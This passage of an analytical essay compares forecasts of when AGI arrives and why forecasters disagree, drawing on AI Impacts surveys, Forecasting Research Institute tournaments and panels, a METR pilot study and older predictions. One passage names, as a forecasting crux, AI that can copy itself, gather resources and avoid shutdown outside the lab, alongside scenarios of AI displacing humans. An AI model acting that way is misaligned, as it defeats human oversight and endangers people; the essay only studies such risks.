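The Metaculus dates come from the site's own list of questions. In October 2022, according to Hadshar, its users expected weakly general AI in 2028 and the stricter kind in 2040. The first date has hardly changed since, but the second is eight years earlier. Metaculus users now expect about four years between the two milestones instead of twelve, so they predict faster progress as well as an earlier date for the stricter kind.

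### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the third survey, gives the forecasts from the 2022 and 2023 surveys of when occupations could be automated.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Much later | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
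| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The wording has hardly changed, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives it in full. The tasks question is about high-level machine intelligence, and the occupations question is about the full automation of every job. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt, and to ignore cases such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. For the tasks question, it also tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the 2042 forecast is conditional on that assumption.

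The gap is puzzling because every occupation consists of tasks. It can't come from asking different kinds of people, because AI Impacts gives most of its questions to a random fraction of the respondents, according to its *FAQ*. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. One possible cause is that before the occupations question, the survey asks about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and asks respondents to name a job that will be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

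People who quote 2042 as the view of AI researchers are quoting the earlier of two answers. AI Impacts acknowledged this in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), calling its headline date biased because the date left out the answers about occupations.

The 2042 forecast comes from averaging researchers' responses and is not the answer of a typical researcher. Each respondent gives three points on a curve, either the years by which the chance reaches three set levels or the chances for three set years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each response, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three researchers put the chance of arrival by 2045 at 80%, 50% and 5%, the middle one has a median of 2045, but the average chance is only 45%, so the combined forecast is later than 2045. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*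 that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

The change over time is more informative, since AI Impacts has kept its questions and methods much the same. The tasks date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024. The passage of time accounts for only eight of those 27 years. The largest shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts published the latest answers more than 18 months after researchers gave them. Those researchers answered before the systems of 2025 and 2026 existed, and would probably give an earlier date now.

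### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who were right about the near future agreed about the distant future. From June to October 2022, superforecasters and experts on various global risks made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Because it couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, it rewarded them on distant questions for predicting what other participants would say.

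AGI has no agreed test, so one question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the book *Superintelligence*, would affirm that it exists. Hadshar gives the median probabilities:

| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

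The experts thought AGI by 2050 was more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' estimates for 2100 were much closer. They mostly disagreed about when AGI would come, not whether. They disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament, and still did after months of argument. The AI experts' figures deserve little weight by themselves, because each is the median of only five answers and so reflects one person's estimate.

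A survey after the tournament again showed that forecasts depend heavily on the question. The superforecasters' 13% for AI that could cheaply replace human labour by 2070 comes from this survey. In the tournament, some of the same people had given a median of 21% to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. The experts gave 25% in the survey and 45.5% in the tournament. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since Bostrom might recognise AGI long before it could replace everyone cheaply. The later survey also offered no reward for accuracy and had more respondents. These differences make it hard to combine the figures into one statement about when either group expects AGI.

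### How to read the panel's 2050

The 2026 panel used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

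The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050, which leaves out the condition. Multiplying the two answers gives the unconditional chance:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

Multiplying the panel's conditional chances by 0.80 gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, about 40% by 2050, and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). That is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057.

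Even this is approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians from separate questions and may come from different people. In an invented panel of three, the members give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it a 50%, 20% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40% as before. But multiplying each member's own two figures gives a 47.5%, 16% and 27% chance of AGI by 2050, with a median of 27%. The shortcut is exact if the panellists who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner. That seems plausible, but we can't confirm it from the published medians.

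The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. The institute confused the two when it reported the answers to a similar question at the panel's launch. It had asked what percentage of the panel would describe progress at the end of 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and it presented the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. But a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report, *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader objected, and titotal published an explanation of the error.

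Still, the panel shows that superforecasters have become less cautious than experts about AI. In 2022 their date was 14 years later than the experts', and in 2026 it was three years earlier. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala wrote the best-known study of old AI predictions, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 predictions, published since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they would otherwise die.

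Their study is a good reason to distrust a confident date from one person, expert or not. It is weaker evidence about surveys, because people who publish predictions are not a representative sample of their field. The date given by AI Impacts' respondents has also moved closer: it is now within the 15-to-25-year range where so many predictions failed, but in 2016 it was 45 years away.

Expert timelines seem to have shortened since 2012 and 2013, because experts now give a similar date for a harder milestone. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report that the four groups of experts they questioned in those years gave even odds that machines could do most professions as well as a typical person by 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' 2042 falls in the same range, but it refers to machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than anyone, which is much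 harder. Müller and Bostrom's sample also included people from a conference on AGI, who probably expected it sooner than most AI researchers did.

### Which forecasts have been right so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

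| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters did worse on every question. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI, but this assumes the four results were independent. All four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A typical question alone favours the experts by about 3 to 1.

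Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts also expected faster change in green technology than the superforecasters did, and were wrong. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. The experts' success on AI could therefore partly reflect a tendency to expect rapid progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

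Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and about quantities that change slowly. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and perhaps slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. This is a reason to trust a group's median more than one person's date, including Clark's.

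The newer panel also seems to have underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert "is substantially underestimating the progress" of the best systems.

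One reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had together already solved three, so the advance was smaller than it looked from the scores. The small number of problems matters less than it might seem, because a model able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 right only about one time in twenty, though the best of several models would do so more often. The institute also cites the tournament results to support its conclusion.

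The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons give it further support. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours, so almost all the predicted growth had happened with more than seven months to go. The same experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Together, these two answers imply a sharp slowdown:

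log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) = 1.2 doublings in about eight months

log₂(8 ÷ 3.4) = 1.2 doublings in three to four years

Each doubling would take about seven months in 2026 and at least two and a half years after that. Few of the trends or models behind published timelines would produce such a sharp slowdown so soon. Some experts may have doubted that METR could measure an eight-hour horizon, since it corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, well beyond the range of the current tasks. Others may not have compared their two answers. The superforecasters predicted eight hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

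A less select group made the same error. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024, and OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's reported 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was already above the median that people who responded before the announcement had predicted for the end of 2025. By contrast, events have moved more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted.

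### What a good record says about take-off

These results are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but they are much weaker evidence about how fast take-off would be. People did nearly all the AI research while these questions were open, and an intelligence explosion depends on what happens once AI does the research. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about how quickly ideas get harder to find or how much computing power experiments need.

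Suppose one person expects steady growth for thirty years and another expects the same growth until 2028, then explosive growth. They would give the same forecasts for every benchmark in 2026, so the results couldn't favour either of them. The rule that extended current trends did well in the tournament, but it would also have done well right up to the start of a take-off. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risks.

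Some forecasts address the speed of progress more directly. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, experts and superforecasters surveyed by METR gave an 8–20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. METR later found that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, which is a large step toward a tripling but covers only one company.

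The tournament's next AI questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which the AI experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the AI experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. On this question, several more years without AGI would therefore be weak evidence against short timelines, whereas an early arrival would badly damage the superforecasters' record on AI.

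### How the choice of respondents shapes the median

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has published in six leading AI conferences and journals. In 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%, down from 15% the year before. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts thinks the sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, because these companies now publish less at such venues. The sample therefore lacks many of the people who have used unreleased models and seen how much they help with research. If those people have shorter timelines, as their employers' public statements suggest, the survey's median is too late to represent the whole field.

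Critics more often suspect the opposite bias, that people worried about AI are keener to answer. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and describing the survey only as being about the future of AI progress. Just 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a surplus of people with a strong interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the result. AI Impacts also found that people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to answer, and that those who did answer expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so correcting for this would make the date slightly earlier.

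A much smaller survey produced earlier dates. The technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, as Playtech.ro reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer fell around 2030. The sample is small, but chance alone can't explain a difference of more than a decade from AI Impacts' 2042. Cybernews also asked almost two years later than AI Impacts, and its definition required AI to match a trained person at many tasks rather than beat all workers at every task.

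Superforecasters earned the name by forecasting questions that resolved fairly soon, which doesn't qualify them to judge AI in particular. Forecasters with that kind of record can also disagree by enough to lead to very different decisions. Samotsvety, a group known for winning forecasting competitions, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 in January 2023, according to Hadshar. Three months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance to Bostrom affirming by 2030 that AGI exists. Samotsvety used a different definition, based on a demanding version of the Turing test, and had seen ChatGPT by then, which probably explains some of the gap.

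Laboratory leaders are the group most strongly selected for expecting powerful AI soon. People who thought it was decades away would have had less reason to found a company to build it, and founders benefit when investors believe it is close. But the leaders also see unreleased systems before anyone else, so their forecasts can't be dismissed as salesmanship. Portfolio.hu notes that the panel's median expert expects considerably less progress than they do. The experts have been too cautious about recent benchmarks, which somewhat narrows their gap with the leaders, but those results don't test Clark's forecast that AI could soon build its own successor.

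The groups also read one another's forecasts. One tournament team cited forecasts from Cotra, Kurzweil and Metaculus as reasons to expect AGI sooner, and argued that it might be wise to defer to people who had thought hard about the question. Another argument included AI Impacts' 2059 date and a Metaculus date that had recently moved 15 years earlier. When several groups move their dates earlier around the same time, some may be responding to new AI systems and others to the groups that moved first.

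## Why do forecasters disagree when they see the same evidence?

Forecasters who read the same papers, follow the same benchmarks and study one another's predictions can still arrive at dates decades apart. Private data inside AI companies explains some of this, but two people who saw all of it could still disagree, perhaps because they started with different views or give the evidence different weight.

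### Different starting points, different weights

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, works with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if take-off is near ÷ chance of it if take-off isn't near)

Suppose a new result is five times more likely if take-off is near than if it isn't. A forecaster who began with a 1% chance of a near take-off had odds of 1 to 99, which become 5 to 99, or about 5%. One who began at 50% had even odds, which become 5 to 1, or about 83%. Both updated correctly, but the gap between them grew from 49 percentage points to about 78.

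More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring them together:

| Results seen | Forecaster who began at 1% | Forecaster who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 83% |
| 2 | 20% | 96% |
| 3 | 56% | 99% |
| 4 | 86% | 99.8% |

This works only if the results are independent, and the tournament's benchmark results were not. Someone who saw only the first two rows would see the disagreement between two reasonable people grow.

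Forecasters may also disagree on the number five, which the table holds fixed. Suppose three people all begin at 20% and see an AI get a record score on a programming test. The first thinks the score is five times as likely if take-off is near as if it is not, and moves to 56%. The second thinks the developer would have reached that score anyway by training on similar problems, and stays at 20%. The third expected an even better score by now if take-off were near, so considers this one half as likely in that case and drops to 11%. The same result has left their estimates as much as 45 percentage points apart.

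With real forecasters, somebody has to ask them what they would believe if a particular thing happened. Two small studies have done this.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know why its 2022 tournament had changed so few minds about AI. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The answer depends partly on when powerful AI arrives, and the participants also made several forecasts about timing and speed.

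Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The organisers picked them because they had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, whom the organisers expected to put the probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

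The two groups argued for eight weeks on a private forum and in video calls. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views before looking for evidence that might resolve their disagreement. The sceptics also had a reading list and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

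| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI outdoes people's thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
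| AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small movement on the main question had little to do with the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the concerned group's median odds were still about 200 times those of the sceptics. By the arithmetic above, raising the median sceptic's forecast to 20% would take between three and four independent results, each five times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

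Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause. In a survey afterwards, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, which is evidence against the idea that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worry. Seven of the sceptics and six of the concerned participants said they were satisfied with the opposing group. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a deeper kind of understanding might take longer than eight weeks.

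### The search for a deciding question

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. They narrowed these to a few dozen, nearly all of which would be answered by 2030. The one expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

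Learning whether testers find these abilities by the end of 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap. In the typical pair, the sceptic put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If testers found the abilities, the concerned participant would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move, so they would disagree more. If testers didn't find them, the concerned participant would come down to 19.4%. Both thought this second outcome was more likely, so on average they would end up slightly closer, mostly because the concerned participant would lower their estimate.

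The two groups' median answers show both sources of disagreement. If testers found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. Some in the concerned group thought the finding would mean dangerous AI was closer than they had believed. Others thought it would be good news, because the tests had worked and caught the problem in time. Although the sceptics would change their forecast far more, they would still end up far below the concerned group because they started so low.

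The 5% figure probably makes near-term evidence look less useful than it is. Participants considered one question at a time, and several surprises together might move them much further. Mathematics also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone whose probability is 0.1% today can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of it being above 1% later, because that chance alone would put today's probability above 0.1%. So even a completely open-minded forecaster with a very low probability must expect most evidence to change their forecast very little.

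The participants sometimes disagreed about whether a given outcome should raise or lower their concern. Ten of the 22 said that a year of economic growth above 15% would make them more worried about existential catastrophe, eight said it would make them less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Those who would worry less argued that people must have learned to control powerful AI if they were getting so much useful work out of it. Those who would worry more saw the growth as a sign that dangerously capable AI existed. Both camps included people who would worry more and people who would worry less. Seeing explosive growth would therefore not have settled this group's argument about risk, and would have added a disagreement about what the growth meant.

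Individual forecasters are also unsure how much weight to give a piece of evidence. The organisers asked twice about a series of accidents in which AI killed increasing numbers of people before 2030. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median probability of existential catastrophe after such accidents was 37%, higher than their starting estimate. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median describes the group poorly. But if more time can change whether people see an event as a bad sign or a good one, it isn't surprising that different forecasters give it different weights.

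### Agreement about AI, disagreement about its effects

The median sceptic in the table was 90% sure that AI would outdo human thinking in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100, slightly surer than the median concerned participant. But the median sceptic didn't expect AI to displace humans as the main force in the world until 2450, at least 350 years later. The concerned group's median date for that displacement was 2045, only 22 years after the study.

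Part of the difference may come from when each group expected AI to reach that level this century, which the question didn't ask. But even a date late in the century wouldn't explain a wait until 2450. The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long wait. The last few per cent of tasks might be important ones that still needed people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software. AI might run out of useful data, though two sceptics said in follow-up interviews that they would change their views if it could learn from sensory experience as people do. People might also decide not to use AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, against 4% for the concerned group. This is much the same dispute as the one over AI as a normal technology.

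The two groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad for people, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this one of the most thought-provoking results. The concerned group placed most of the risk before 2100, giving 35% for that period and only 4% for everything after. The sceptics placed most of it later, giving 7.6% for the years before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the rest. (These are medians from separate questions, so they don't add up exactly.) Forecasts nine centuries ahead are close to guesswork, but these show that the sceptics did not simply think AI was harmless.

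Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement came from broader views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future are seldom right. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a real system do something dangerous first.

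The groups even used the same kind of calculation to reach opposite results. A sceptic lists everything that has to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five such steps, each with a 30% chance given the ones before, the total is

0.3⁵ = 0.24%

A concerned participant lists everything that has to go right. If survival takes five steps, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance that at least one fails is

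1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

These numbers are invented, but the participants described their reasoning this way. The result depends on which outcome the forecaster thinks needs explaining, and that choice comes before any evidence about AI. Neither list is wrong in itself, but both can mislead. The sceptic's list omits other routes to catastrophe, and the concerned participant's list omits the possibility that people notice a failed step and repair it.

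### METR's pilot study

The collaboration asked mostly about catastrophe. In a smaller study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked directly about acceleration. It surveyed ten superforecasters and eight people it called experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

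METR then asked what they would think if AI reached certain levels of research skill, and what would follow if the acceleration happened.

| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

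Superforecasters and experts nearly agreed about acceleration once they assumed that AI could do a month-long research project. The superforecasters closed almost all of the gap, changing their forecasts as if that achievement were 2.5 times as likely in a world with the acceleration as in one without it. The experts barely changed theirs, possibly because they already expected AI to reach that level, and an event that forecasters expect can't change their minds much.

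Both groups largely accepted that they would learn little from high scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks. Many participants expected AI to achieve such scores by 2027 anyway. One argued, like the second forecaster in the programming example, that developers would end up training for the test, even if unintentionally, so a good score might not carry over to other work.

The two groups still disagreed about the effects on society, including the chance of extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. They disagreed even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR reports that this assumption raised both groups' probabilities by similar proportions, but the superforecasters' probabilities started so low that they barely rose in absolute terms. This looks like the first Bayesian example, with similar evidence and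 very different starting points.

The groups may also have imagined different events. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were divided on whether it did. Someone who pictures a machine that can do any job is judging different effects from someone who pictures better chatbots. A clearer question might have narrowed the gap, though the superforecasters also cited physical obstacles and human intervention, which would apply to AGI as well.

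With 18 participants, the medians could easily have been different. Some answers to the same question differed by several orders of magnitude, and METR warns that the experts don't represent AI researchers in general. Only one of them had a doctorate in computer science. The pattern of answers is still more informative than the exact figures, because the same people agreed on one step of the argument and disagreed on the next.

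### Two colleagues and a dozen commenters

Both studies compared groups that differed in several ways at once. Yudkowsky and Shulman had more in common. They were colleagues who knew each other's arguments, and both took an intelligence explosion seriously, but Yudkowsky's 2013 median was about 2035 and Shulman's was about 2080.

Waiting for events would not have settled this disagreement quickly. If we assume for simplicity that each of them gave the explosion a constant yearly chance of starting, Yudkowsky's median of 22 years away implies about 3.1% a year, and Shulman's median of 67 years away implies about 1%. The chance of no explosion in the thirteen years to 2026 is then 66% on Yudkowsky's forecast and 87% on Shulman's. Thirteen years without an explosion would therefore favour Shulman by only 1.3 to 1, much less than the fivefold result in the first example. Two people whose medians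 are 45 years apart can keep disagreeing for decades even if both revise their forecasts perfectly.

In about 1998, Hanson collected comments on Vinge's singularity from about a dozen people, including writers, an economist and AI enthusiasts. They were all responding to the same essay, and nobody had data on machines improving themselves, so their disagreements must have come largely from what they already believed.

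Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast, thought the final stage might take a fraction of a second. Hanson replied to Vinge that computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, but chips had not improved any faster because the design problems had also become harder. He added that average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century, but the rise had not accelerated. Another contributor had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but thought the next large improvements in intelligence could take years, decades or even centuries. He expected a "Surge" instead of a singularity because a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and people's cooperation.

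One commenter argued that people extrapolate whichever quantity is growing most impressively at the time, often shortly before it slows down. They did this with population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and by the late 1990s they had moved on to computing power. This is a fair warning about any forecast built on a single trend, including METR's time horizons, though computing power kept growing for decades after he wrote.

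Hopes also seem to have contributed to the disagreement. The science-fiction writer David Brin said he believed in a coming singularity because the alternative was too awful to accept. Weapons of mass destruction were spreading, and he thought only a rapid growth in wisdom could keep people safe from them. His reason for wanting a singularity doesn't make one more likely. It is hard to tell how common this motive is, because few forecasters would admit to it as openly as Brin did.

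### Training, models, trust or selection?

Forecasters' training probably affects which examples come to mind first, but it predicts their dates poorly. The contributor who expected a surge thought that computer scientists could imagine a sudden transformation of the world more easily than economists could, but some of the best-known forecasters are exceptions. Hanson, an economist, expects a sudden jump in growth, while Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, expect gradual change. In the adversarial collaboration, two of the sceptics were experts rather than superforecasters, and several of the concerned participants had strong forecasting records.

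How people end up in each group explains more, at least about the size of the gaps. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%, about an eightfold difference. The collaboration's two groups began at 25% and 0.1% on a similar question, a 250-fold difference. That question also counted permanent collapse, but this can't account for most of the increase. The collaboration's organisers chose people for holding strong and opposite views, and recruited the worried ones largely through a network that funds work on AI risk. The 25% and 0.1% therefore reflect how participants were chosen, not what AI experts and good forecasters think in general.

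People in the same community still disagree on the details. Yudkowsky and Shulman disagreed even though they were colleagues. The concerned participants' first answers ranged from 4% to 65%, and the sceptics' from one in a billion to 3%. Most of Hanson's commenters belonged to communities that took superhuman AI for granted, yet they disagreed about whether the change would take less than a second or more than a century. A community seems to have more influence on whether its members expect powerful AI to matter than on when or how fast they expect it to come.

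Trust in sources is a better explanation for why the gaps last. For each group in the collaboration, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. The concerned group would give some weight to superforecasters becoming worried, but less than the sceptics would. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly not blind loyalty. If someone whose reasoning you respect changes their mind, they have probably seen something that would convince you too, but you learn little when someone you think reasons poorly does the same.

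But distrust can't be the whole cause, because the gap remains even when both sides accept the evidence. Both would treat a finding from METR as real, and their forecasts would still be 1% and 25%. In METR's own study, participants didn't have to trust anybody, since they were told to assume that AI progress had tripled, but they still gave very different chances of extreme effects.

The remaining explanation, which fits both studies best, is that forecasters have different models of how AI's abilities turn into effects on the world. The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed that AI would probably surpass human thinking this century but disagreed by four centuries about what would follow. METR's two groups agreed fairly well about how automated research would affect AI progress but disagreed about how AI progress would affect everything else. Both disagreements were about how software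 interacts with factories, laws and people, where forecasters have to rely on their preferred historical comparisons.

Yudkowsky and Shulman are an exception, since both accepted that an explosion could happen but disagreed about when. So are Kokotajlo and Lifland, who use the same model with different inputs. Differences between models are therefore a good explanation for disagreement about the consequences of AI, but a weaker one for disagreement about when it will arrive.

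Neither study can show where the models come from, because both surveyed people only after they had joined a group. People may join a group because they already believe that the world can change suddenly, or they may learn to believe it from their new colleagues. Distinguishing these explanations would require recording students' forecasts before some of them went to work on AI safety and others took up economics or forecasting, then asking them the same questions several years later.

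## How do nuclear war and other catastrophes enter these forecasts?

Both sceptics and enthusiasts mostly forecast what AI will do if people keep developing it, but a large war could stop that development. Vinge took this possibility seriously. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, describes several futures in which superhuman intelligence never arrives.

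In his slides, Vinge still called the singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. That is compatible with thinking catastrophe more likely, as someone would who gave catastrophe a 50% chance, a singularity 35% and slower change 15%. The foundation's summary of the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), omits the qualifier and reports that Vinge thought the singularity the most likely outcome of all. The slides are the better guide because he wrote them himself, and Vinge (2005) had also told a computing conference that the singularity was the most likely "of the non-disasters".

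### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Vinge thought the singularity might never happen because nobody would work out how to write the software. Companies would start huge projects to exploit more powerful hardware, and the projects would fail too badly for any amount of money to hide. Customers would then have less reason to buy better chips, so manufacturers would improve them more slowly, even without any physical limit. Research on new materials would stagnate for lack of better computers. This is the reverse of Good's feedback loop, with each slowdown causing another. Vinge called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 still asking where the singularity was.

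AI developers have since found software that improves as they add computing power, so this part of the talk now looks wrong. But the three futures Vinge described next would apply equally if AI progress stalled for some other reason.

In "A Return to MADness", countries return to nuclear confrontation because of environmental stress that a singularity might have relieved. MAD stands for mutually assured destruction, in which each side deters the other by being able to destroy it. Vinge pointed out that between 1970 and 1990, tens of thousands of nuclear weapons might have gone off within days, perhaps without any deliberate political decision. He was sceptical of the best-known claims about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. But he thought that MAD planners keep raising how much damage they consider acceptable, and that very clever people with enormous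 resources work to increase the destruction.

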